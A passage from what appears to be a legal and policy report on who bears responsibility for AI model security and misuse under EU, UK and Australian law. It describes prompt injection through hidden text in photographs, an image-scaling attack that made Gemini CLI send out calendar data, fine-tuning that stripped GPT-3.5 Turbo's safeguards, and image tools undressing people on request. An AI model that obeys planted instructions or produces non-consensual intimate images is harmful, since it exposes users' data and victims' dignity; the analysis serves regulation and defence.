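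The Act's list for integrators does not include attack success rates. Providers of the most capable models have to describe their adversarial testing in a separate set of documents, which goes on request to the AI Office, not to the integrator that has to build a secure app. An integrator can argue for more, because the documentation must help it understand the model's "capabilities and limitations", and a tendency to obey text in photographs is surely a limitation. Signatories that accepted the transparency chapter of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also agreed to answer integrators' requests for necessary further information, normally within 14 days, so the insurer should ask in writing.

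This duty doesn't cover every model, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet it for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. Some open-weight models are exempt. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a model made only to reconstruct missing parts of an image does not count as general-purpose, however much computing its training took. A company that builds a photo-repair tool on such a model therefore has no right to documents under Article 53.

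PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the supplier normally keeps the duties for the model, while the integrator takes on those for the finished system. The exception is when the supplier has explicitly excluded the EU market. An integrator that sells its product there anyway then counts as the model's provider too, and would have to document a model it did not train.

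Article 25 goes further, but only for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional plan among parliamentary officials to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The amended text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement.

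Under the same amendments, when someone turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the company must give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The known failure modes are the most important thing for a hospital to learn from its supplier. But the original company has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

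Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use under the written-agreement rule as well, for example in their terms of use, but this would not protect a supplier that knew of the use and accepted it. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system, because duties meant for hospitals and employers could otherwise spread to ordinary web services. The proposal would suit large suppliers, and CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, produced the series with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

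The practical argument for it is still strong, since nobody can sign an agreement with a company they cannot identify. Schnurr instead proposes that each supplier collect information from its own suppliers and pass it down the chain. This approach is weak because Article 25 barely covers those earlier links. If Microsoft's contract with a model developer does not require the developer to share test results, Microsoft has none to pass on.

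The motor insurer's app is probably not high-risk, so Article 25 will not help the insurer. Hospitals cannot rely on Article 25 for diagnostic software until August 2028.

### Repairs that only the supplier can make

The insurer can filter photographs, restrict what its app may do, or switch suppliers. But it cannot retrain a closed model, so it cannot fix weaknesses that arose in pretraining, such as the modality gap.

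The supplier also decides when to replace a model. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. With only 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs three months to test a replacement would have to use a model it had not finished testing or go without one.

Financial firms have the same difficulty with other software. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to act on poor patching (the distribution of fixes for known flaws) by large technology companies. Even a bank that installs fixes promptly has to wait for its supplier to write them.

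Central control has an advantage, though, because a supplier's repair to a hosted model reaches every customer at once. But the insurer cannot demand a quick repair for a weakness that matters mainly to motor insurers.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, which gives those customers a little more control and possibly more duties. The AI Act treats changes to systems and changes to models differently.

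Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. The European Commission's *Article 25* summary adds a third case, in which a company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A clinic that adapts a general chatbot to diagnose skin cancer from photographs would probably become a provider this way. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

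For general-purpose models, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a computing threshold instead. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations to make the company a provider.

Suppliers often don't disclose how much computing they used to train a model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier who cannot estimate this figure should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. In the example above, the modifier would then reach the threshold with a third of the computing it would otherwise need, so a supplier's secrecy can subject its customer to a stricter rule.

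In practice, almost nobody will come close. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 50,000 claim photographs, each represented by 2,000 tokens. A common estimate of training computing is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^8 tokens = 6 × 10^19 operations.

That is less than one 50,000th of the substitute threshold for a model with systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to qualify. A company that does qualify has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

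The threshold spares small developers, as the Commission wanted, but it is a poor measure of security because a tiny modification can remove a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to get past its safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though by less. The model handled only text and is now old, but the experiment shows how little computing such a change can take. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can judge cases individually, so it could treat such a small modification as significant. However, a company that followed the one-third rule would have good grounds to object.

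### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital components to check that parts from other companies do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component and deal with it in its own product.

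These checks suit a model installed inside a product better than one that the manufacturer rents. The Act covers processing on remote servers only if the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. It probably covers the insurer's phone app and the servers its engineers built for it, but probably not a general model running on an AI company's machines. The insurer would then have to secure its app, while the AI company would have no duty under this law to fix the model.

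Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national cyber security team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

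The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That is broad enough to include an app's tendency to obey instructions in photographs, even if its maker calls it something else. But the 24-hour deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the weakness without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it.

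### Who bears the loss under the contract

In their 2025 standard terms for business customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud each limited their liability, with some exceptions, to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and required customers to cover claims that others brought over the customers' own applications. Anthropic made customers responsible for judging whether an answer suited their purpose and whether a person should review it first.

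If the insurer had paid EUR 60,000 in fees over the year and a leak cost it EUR 2 million, it could recover at most 3 per cent of that loss under such a limit. It would first have to show that the AI company had broken the contract, which would be difficult because the terms did not promise that the model would ignore instructions in a photograph.

The same three suppliers agreed to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Those promises made AI easier to sell to worried legal departments, and they show that suppliers will accept some risks when enough customers care. The standard terms contained no comparable promise about prompt injection through images. A large insurer might negotiate one, but a small software firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

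A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* calls companies caught between two contracts the "squeezed middle". A software company may promise a hospital that its scan reader is secure, while the developer of the underlying model promises the software company much less. The software company is liable for the difference, which could easily exceed its assets.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets minimum terms for financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. A supplier must help when an incident affects its service, either at no extra charge or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit. The insurer can cite these terms as a reason to refuse a standard contract, but they do not set the supplier's share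 of the losses.

### Regulators with no power over the supplier

Under the AI Act, a national authority supervises the claims app, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose model inside it. According to the European Commission, a national authority that needs the model's technical documentation can ask the AI Office to request it. But the national authority cannot order the AI company to change the model, even if it has shown that the model caused the problem.

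Similarly, an insurance supervisor can order the insurer to stop using the app, but its ordinary powers do not extend to the AI company. DORA provides an exception for suppliers that the EU's three financial authorities designate as critical.

The authorities designated the first critical technology providers in November 2025. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). This is a sensible way to find out which firms depend on which providers, but a model rented through a cloud company may appear in those registers mainly as cloud spending.

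Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list has 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, though there is no timetable for adding them. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Their interest is understandable, since official oversight could reassure cautious banks.

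No company that mainly develops models has been designated for this oversight, but some that also supply models have. Designation lets the lead overseer demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. The overseer can penalise a company that withholds information, but it cannot fine one merely for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend their use of the service. Legislators designed the regime mainly to address outages and dependence on a few suppliers, and an overseer might spend years on those before examining how a model handles photographs.

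Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. If an AI company's EU subsidiary were listed, the people who decide how to train the next model would probably still work for the American parent.

The UK has a similar regime. The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that five more followed on 17 November, none of them a specialist model developer. For each designated company, the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee only the services that many financial firms depend on. Google Cloud's designation therefore doesn't by itself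 bring Google's image models under supervision.

Designating a supplier does not relieve the insurer of responsibility in either system. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes that British firms must still check their suppliers and plan for failures, so they cannot treat an official list as proof that a supplier is secure. Insurers must therefore manage a risk that they have limited means to examine.

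### What happens to a report about an image attack

Outside researchers find many of these weaknesses, but they often have no obvious place to report them. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by Morozova and Hussain of the security company Trail of Bits, described pictures whose hidden text appeared only after an application shrank them for its model. The researchers used one to make Google's Gemini CLI, an assistant for programmers, send a user's calendar data to an outside address.

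The attack needed an image-shrinking step, a model that followed instructions in images, and a tool that acted without asking the user. Different companies may supply each of these, so a researcher who tells only the model's developer may leave the others unaware of the attack. The integrator might be able to stop the attack fastest by requiring user confirmation, but the researcher may not know which integrators use the model.

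Google told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the problem was not a vulnerability in the tool's default, secure configuration, because a user had to override a safeguard first. It promised a clearer warning for users who do this. Google's response reasonably described the product as it was meant to be used, but did not settle whether the model should have followed the hidden text.

Conventional software flaws usually receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets every affected company refer to the same problem. Many large vendors assign these numbers for their own products, so they have great influence over what counts as a flaw, though the person who reported the problem can dispute their decision. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending the victim an email. This shows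 that a prompt injection can receive an identifier, at least when it makes a named product leak data.

A weakness in a model's general behaviour is less likely to get a CVE identifier. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps companies deal with shared flaws, published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several major developers. The note had its own number but no CVE identifier, so anyone who searched only the CVE catalogue would have missed it.

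Vendors have technical reasons for calling such problems unwanted behaviour. A conventional flaw sits in particular versions of a program, and a patch removes it. A model may follow a hidden instruction in one photograph but not in the next, and there may be no line of code to correct. Its developer may also change the hosted version without giving it a new public version number. A catalogue of every sentence that misled a model would soon be useless.

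They also have commercial reasons. Recognising a vulnerability can mean paying the researcher, answering customers' questions and, since September 2026, reporting it to the authorities if someone exploits it in a product. The label should therefore depend on the consequences. An odd description of a holiday photograph is unwanted behaviour, but an app that gives one customer's file to another has a security flaw, even if the attack works only occasionally.

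*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system that would avoid much of this argument. It defines flaws broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy or have other undesirable effects. Researchers would file standard reports giving the system's version, steps to reproduce the problem and the likely harm. Developers would accept reports on this wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected, because an attack on one model often works on others.

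Parts of this now exist. In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws. Google pays for reports of attacks that leak data or make a product act without permission, but directs people to report jailbreaks and harmful answers through the ordinary feedback buttons. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published standard wording that its customers can adopt to promise legal protection for good-faith AI research.

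OpenAI followed in March 2026 with a programme for safety problems that are not conventional vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections that hijack an agent or leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. This condition spares OpenAI's staff from investigating results that nobody can repeat. But it excludes an attack that works 40 per cent of the time, even though five independent attempts would give an attacker a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

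There has been less progress towards a coordination centre. The CERT Coordination Center does some of such a centre's work, but no central body routinely sends reports about models to all the integrators that need them.

### The claims app leaks a customer's file

Suppose an insurer builds a claims app using a model it rents through a cloud company, which hosts the model for the AI company that trained it. The insurer's engineers give the app access to every customer's record so that it can look for earlier claims. In December 2026, a man uses the app to claim for a dented door. His photograph contains a faint written instruction to find another customer and include her file in the reply. The app sends him the woman's address, bank details and medical notes from an accident.

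Before the leak, the insurer owed the woman appropriate security for her data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under DORA, it also owed its financial supervisor a working system for managing technology risks. The cloud company owed the insurer secure processing of the data and the contract terms that DORA requires. The AI company owed the documentation required by Article 53 to companies building on its model, but it did not have to tell them how often the model follows instructions written in photographs.

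After the leak, most of the duties fall on the insurer.

| Who must act | Who must be told | When | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Financial supervisor, if the incident counts as major | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of discovering it | DORA |
| Insurer, as maker of the app | National cyber security team and ENISA | Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation | Cyber Resilience Act |
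| Insurer | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of the breach | GDPR |
| Insurer | The woman, if the risk to her is high | Without undue delay | GDPR |
| Cloud company, if it discovers the breach | Insurer | Without undue delay | GDPR |
| AI company, if this is a serious incident and the model has systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | AI Act |

One leaked file may not count as a major incident under DORA, and the AI company could plausibly argue that the leak is not a serious incident for the model. Schnurr points to another duty, under the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The provider of any AI system, high-risk or not, must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer provides the app, so it has this duty too.

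Much of the blame belongs to the insurer. If its engineers had limited the app to the claimant's own record, the hidden text could not have exposed anyone else's. They could have done this without seeing inside the model or asking the AI company for help. They could also have used a separate program to check for earlier claims and return only a yes or no.

If the hidden text instead makes the app describe a scratch as a wrecked door, restricting access to files does not help, because the app has to read the photograph to do its job. The insurer can add human checks, but it cannot make the model better at ignoring the text. No law in this example gives the insurer a right to the AI company's test results or to a fix by a certain date. The insurer's supervisor can stop the app but cannot order changes to the model.

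The woman has rights against the insurer and perhaps against the cloud company, and a court would have to decide on any compensation. She has no contract with the AI company, which may never have received her data.

The insurer will probably tell its suppliers about the attack, if only to ask for help. The AI company must keep its documentation up to date, but no EU law clearly requires it to warn every other integrator about this attack. If the company had chosen to follow EN 304 223, it would have to tell system operators about a threat it cannot resolve. Without such a warning, another insurer that uses the same model may not learn of the weakness until someone sends a similar photograph to its app.

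## Openly released image models and the sites that host them

An insurer that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to fix problems without waiting for a supplier, test it without asking permission, and keep customers' photographs on its own computers. Everyone else who downloads the model has the same freedom, including people who want to make fake intimate images, and the developer cannot revoke it.

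### What a developer gives up at release

People who use a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer or a host controls. That company can refuse a request, suspend an account or quickly replace the model. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so the developer doesn't see the requests or the images. The developer can publish a safer version, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

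Users can also remove safeguards. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. The filter checks each finished picture and returns an error if the picture looks sexually explicit. Because it is separate from the model, someone running the model at home can leave it out. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals trained into a model, as it did with the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo.

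Users can also add abilities through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. For example, a table of parameters with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns contains 9 million numbers. LoRA can approximate a change to it by multiplying two thin tables, one of 3,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 3,000. Together these contain 96,000 numbers, about 1 per cent as many. People can share the extra parameters as a small add-on file and load it into the original model.

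Many add-ons teach a drawing style or a type of object, but some teach the model to depict a particular person. An add-on of this second kind can be made without sexual pictures, because the original model or another add-on can supply the nudity. Each uploader can then truthfully say that their file has lawful uses. Making an add-on also takes far less computing than the EU threshold at which someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider.

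### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used two samples to look for models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, sites where users share AI models.

| | Models tagged "Celebrity" | Models labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Civitai | Civitai and Hugging Face |
| How the researchers found them | Uploaders' own tags | Names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two model families |
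| Models of real people | 34,439 | About 2,080 |
| Downloads | 14.9 million | 1.5 million on Civitai |
| Share depicting women | 97 of the 100 most downloaded | 96% |

The number of downloads doesn't show how many images people made, because one person may never use a file while another makes thousands of images with it. The count of models also leaves out those that people shared privately, so it understates how many existed.

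The number of models intended for sexual pictures is less certain. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags, so the true share is probably higher. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models would produce.

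Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. According to the study, a small number of photographs and a consumer-grade computer are enough to make an add-on, so almost anyone with pictures online could be a target.

The data end in December 2024, when users uploaded almost 2,400 new celebrity models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. That July, the technology site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had been on Civitai. Civitai once had far more than that, so the ban probably reduced the public supply even though some models moved.

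### What people ask image editors to do

Newer image editors can work from a single photograph, without a separate file for each person. Hugging Face offers many of them through Spaces, small web apps that let visitors try a model in their browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the watchdog AI Forensics, used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that make images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. A code review could miss protection inside the model itself, but in the same study seven of nine leading tools undressed a woman in an image on request.

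The researchers then ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, recording what visitors asked for and returning an error message every time. Of 1,081 different requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. About 50 sexual requests concerned a minor. Recognisable people made up only 3.6 per cent, so celebrity models show only part of the problem.

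It is doubtful that the 73 per cent is a lower bound. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual images. But every request failed, so some visitors may have reworded theirs and tried again, and each new wording would have counted separately. People may also turn to Hugging Face after other services refuse their requests. The experiment is strong evidence of demand on that site, but not of how people use image editors in general.

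### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. In 2025, its analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14 per cent more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

The change in videos was much larger. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports 3,443 videos in 2025, while The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports 13 in 2024. Subtracting the videos from the totals suggests that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. About two-thirds of the videos were in the most severe category under UK law.

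Reports containing AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of still images fell, but that may not mean offenders made fewer, because these numbers depend on where analysts look and what people report.

A separate British service lets children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

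The IWF does not break down its totals by model, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the material came from open-weight models. In a poll published with the March figures, 82 per cent of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Lawmakers who agree still have to decide who should be responsible for making these systems safe.

### Four places to put a duty

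| Where the duty applies | What a law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluding abuse material and perhaps all explicit pictures | Abilities that users add later |
| Release | Testing for foreseeable misuse before publication | Changes that users make afterwards |
| Hosting site | Checking uploads, handling reports and removing models | Private sharing and uncooperative hosts |
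| App | Filtering requests and pictures, suspending abusers | People who run the model themselves |

Excluding child abuse material from training data should be uncontroversial, since possessing it is generally a crime. Excluding all nudity would also affect lawful uses such as medical illustration, and it offers limited protection if users can later train the model to generate nudity.

Developers no longer control every copy of a model after they release it openly, so the recital to the EU's ban sets lower expectations for open-source providers after release.

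App providers keep control because they can change their filters every day, but many don't use that control well. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) examines apps that have ordinary uses but can also put someone's face into a sexual picture. A rule that covered only apps advertised for undressing people would miss these apps.

### Australia's duties for generators and hosts

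Australia regulates both apps and hosting sites. In 2024 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, issued an industry standard titled *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)*. Although it is called a standard, it is binding. It has applied since December 2024 to services that people in Australia use, wherever the provider is based.

Under the standard, a service is a "high impact" generator if it lets people make material with AI and could produce content in Australia's most restricted categories, including explicit sexual content. A service is outside the category if its controls make this risk "immaterial". This gives providers a reason to build good safeguards, though the standard doesn't specify an attack success rate at which the risk becomes immaterial. eSafety (2024) says the category may include nudification apps that lack effective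 controls against use on children.

A "model distribution platform" is a service that makes AI models available and lets users upload their own. Hugging Face and Civitai fit this description. These platforms have fewer duties than high-impact generators, and most of their duties concern child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material.

| Duty | High-impact generator | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit this material in the terms of use and enforce them | Yes | Yes |
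| Require uploaders to reduce the risk from their models | No | Yes |
| Deter and disrupt attempts to make or share it | Yes | Yes |
| Test models regularly and correct them | Yes | No |
| Look for known child abuse images | Yes, where feasible | No |
| Employ enough qualified safety staff | Yes | No |
| Accept and investigate complaints | Yes | Yes |
| State how many models broke the terms, if eSafety asks for a report | No | Yes |

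The duty concerning uploaders extends the standard to decisions about releasing models. A host's terms must require each account holder to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an uploaded model will produce this material. A developer in another country then has a contractual duty to the host, even if eSafety could not easily pursue that developer. If the host learns of a breach, it must enforce the term, and in court it must produce evidence of what it did. It must also act, for example by limiting access to a model, when it learns that someone has used the model to make such material.

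A developer that offers only its own model on its own website is not a model distribution platform, because nobody else can upload there. The rule about uploaders would not apply to it, though other parts of the standard might.

Another weakness of the standard is that Hugging Face does not have to test the image editors in its Spaces, because a host does not become a high-impact generator by letting visitors run the models it hosts. Hugging Face must still disrupt attempts to make child abuse material with these editors. The person who built a Space might have the generator's duties, but could be an anonymous hobbyist.

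The standard also does not list intimate images of adults among the material it covers, so most of the celebrity models in the Oxford study would fall outside it.

### What eSafety enforced and what hosts changed

In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudification services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company had advertised options for "schoolgirl" images. That November, eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn its three services from Australia. The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

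Those checks matter under a second set of rules, which took effect in March 2026 and require services that generate pornography to keep children out. In May, eSafety (2026) gave an Argentina-based nudification provider that had not answered earlier messages 14 days to comply or risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, that service and two related ones then withdrew. By then, the seven most used nudification services in Australia had either left or taken steps to comply.

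This enforcement is faster and broader than Ofcom's fine against a single nudification site, but it has the same limit, because age checks do not protect the people in the pictures from adult users.

eSafety also persuaded Hugging Face to change its terms. The regulator had warned the company that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children. By November 2025 Hugging Face required all account holders to take steps against such misuse of the models they upload. eSafety announced no penalty, but can seek one if the company fails to enforce the new terms.

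The change had no obvious effect on the image editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the following summer. Their study did not test compliance with Australian law, and many of their findings concern adults. Still, Hugging Face's own policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Hawkins and colleagues observed that the company seemed to enforce its rules mainly in response to reports.

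Hugging Face has defended that approach. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson asked people to report content that breaks the rules. The article also quotes Hugging Face executives who had written that, for deepfake pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole."

After the AI Forensics report, France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer* (Loupia, 2026). In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan (2026) of the Joint Economic Committee wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviews hosted tools and how many it had removed. She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it could not technically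 filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform.

That defence is convincing for downloaded models, which run where Hugging Face cannot see them, but weaker for Spaces that run on the company's own computers. Even if no single filter could work with every tool, the company could require popular image editors to include a filter before it lists them.

Australia has since gone further on adult images. Its Parliament passed a wider online safety law in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nude images.

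The words "or used" could matter for general image editors. If a real Space received the same mix of requests as the AI Forensics experiment, most of its use would be abusive even if its operator called it a photo editor. Hugging Face as a whole hosts more than 2.9 million models for many purposes and would not meet that description, so the new power suits individual tools better than hosts.

### The case for open release

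Open release also has security benefits. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. Researchers can retrain the model to find out why it fails, then publish a result that others can repeat on the same version. The supplier of a hosted model may change or withdraw the version before anyone can check the result.

Integrators also benefit from open-weight models. An insurer that can switch to one has more bargaining power over a supplier's prices and terms, and a hospital can use one to analyse scans without sending them to another company. But both have to find and fix the model's weaknesses themselves, or pay someone to do so.

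Defenders of open release object most strongly to making developers liable for other people's changes. In 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models partly responsible for modified copies. She said that a developer cannot predict every use of a model and that the bill would harm open-source work. The governor vetoed the bill. AlgorithmWatch made a similar argument about the EU ban.

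The objection is sound for altered copies. A developer cannot monitor what strangers do with its model or recall the files, so if it had to pay for whatever they did, its only reliable protection would be not to publish the model.

### The case for duties at release and at hosting

Much of the harm requires no changes to a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin got most of the models they tested to undress a figure with one plain request, without trying to bypass safeguards. The models' publishers could have discovered this in a few minutes. Requiring developers to run such tests before release and fix the problems they find would not make them responsible for later changes.

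A common way to judge open models is by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The added risk is fairly clear for intimate fakes, because making them with photo-editing software took skill and time, and open models let people with neither make them quickly. This supports stricter duties for image generators than for open-weight models that only read pictures, such as one an insurer might use to assess dents.

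A host can act more selectively than a developer, for example by removing an add-on that depicts one actress while leaving the original model available to researchers and artists. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. They also note that a small group makes many of these models, so banning repeat offenders could help. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, though almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

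Civitai's record on models depicting children suggests that active checks can work. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. By contrast, tens of thousands of celebrity models were openly labelled, although uploaders may have disguised some models of minors.

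A small non-profit host could struggle to afford checks on every file. A law could require more of sites with millions of downloads, much as what is appropriate under Australia's standard depends partly on a service's scale and reach. Even a well-run host can only prevent further downloads. People who already have a copy can keep using it, and the law can then be enforced against them only through the pictures they make or share.

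## Courts, insurers, app stores and payment companies as enforcers

A nudification site can ignore a foreign regulator more easily than it can operate without a web host or a way to take payments. Hosts and payment companies set conditions in their contracts and can drop customers who break them. Courts can also act without a regulator once a victim or campaign group sues. Insurers and large buyers can exert influence more slowly, by making cover or a purchase depend on security.

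### The Dutch ban on undressing people with Grok

On 4 February 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, demanded that xAI and X stop Grok from undressing people in images. It got no reply, and on 19 February it asked the Amsterdam district court for summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders. The defendants were xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish subsidiary. The court heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March.

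Both sides said they wanted to prevent non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material, but they disagreed about whether the companies had done enough. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) records that the companies' lawyers "categorically" denied that Grok could still make such images. Within days, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, and Grok did not check whether that person had agreed.

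The companies repeated Offlimits' prompts on X and reported that Grok refused them. The judge was not persuaded, and rightly so, because a prompt that works one time in 20 will usually be refused when someone repeats it. The companies had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age because, they said, doing so was illegal. The same legal risk that deters independent testers therefore prevented xAI from showing that its safeguards worked.

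xAI argued that users make the pictures and that Grok is only their instrument. The judge replied that a court can order a company to prevent unlawful images without first deciding whether it is liable for them. xAI controls the image generator, so it was the right party to receive the order.

The court banned xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from making or distributing child abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok violates these bans. For X Corp., this condition covers only the undressing of Dutch residents. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day or part of a day that it disobeys, up to €10 million.

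Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough, since someone in another country could upload a picture of a Dutch woman. But the order protects only Dutch residents, so xAI could comply without changing Grok for everyone if it found a reliable way to recognise them.

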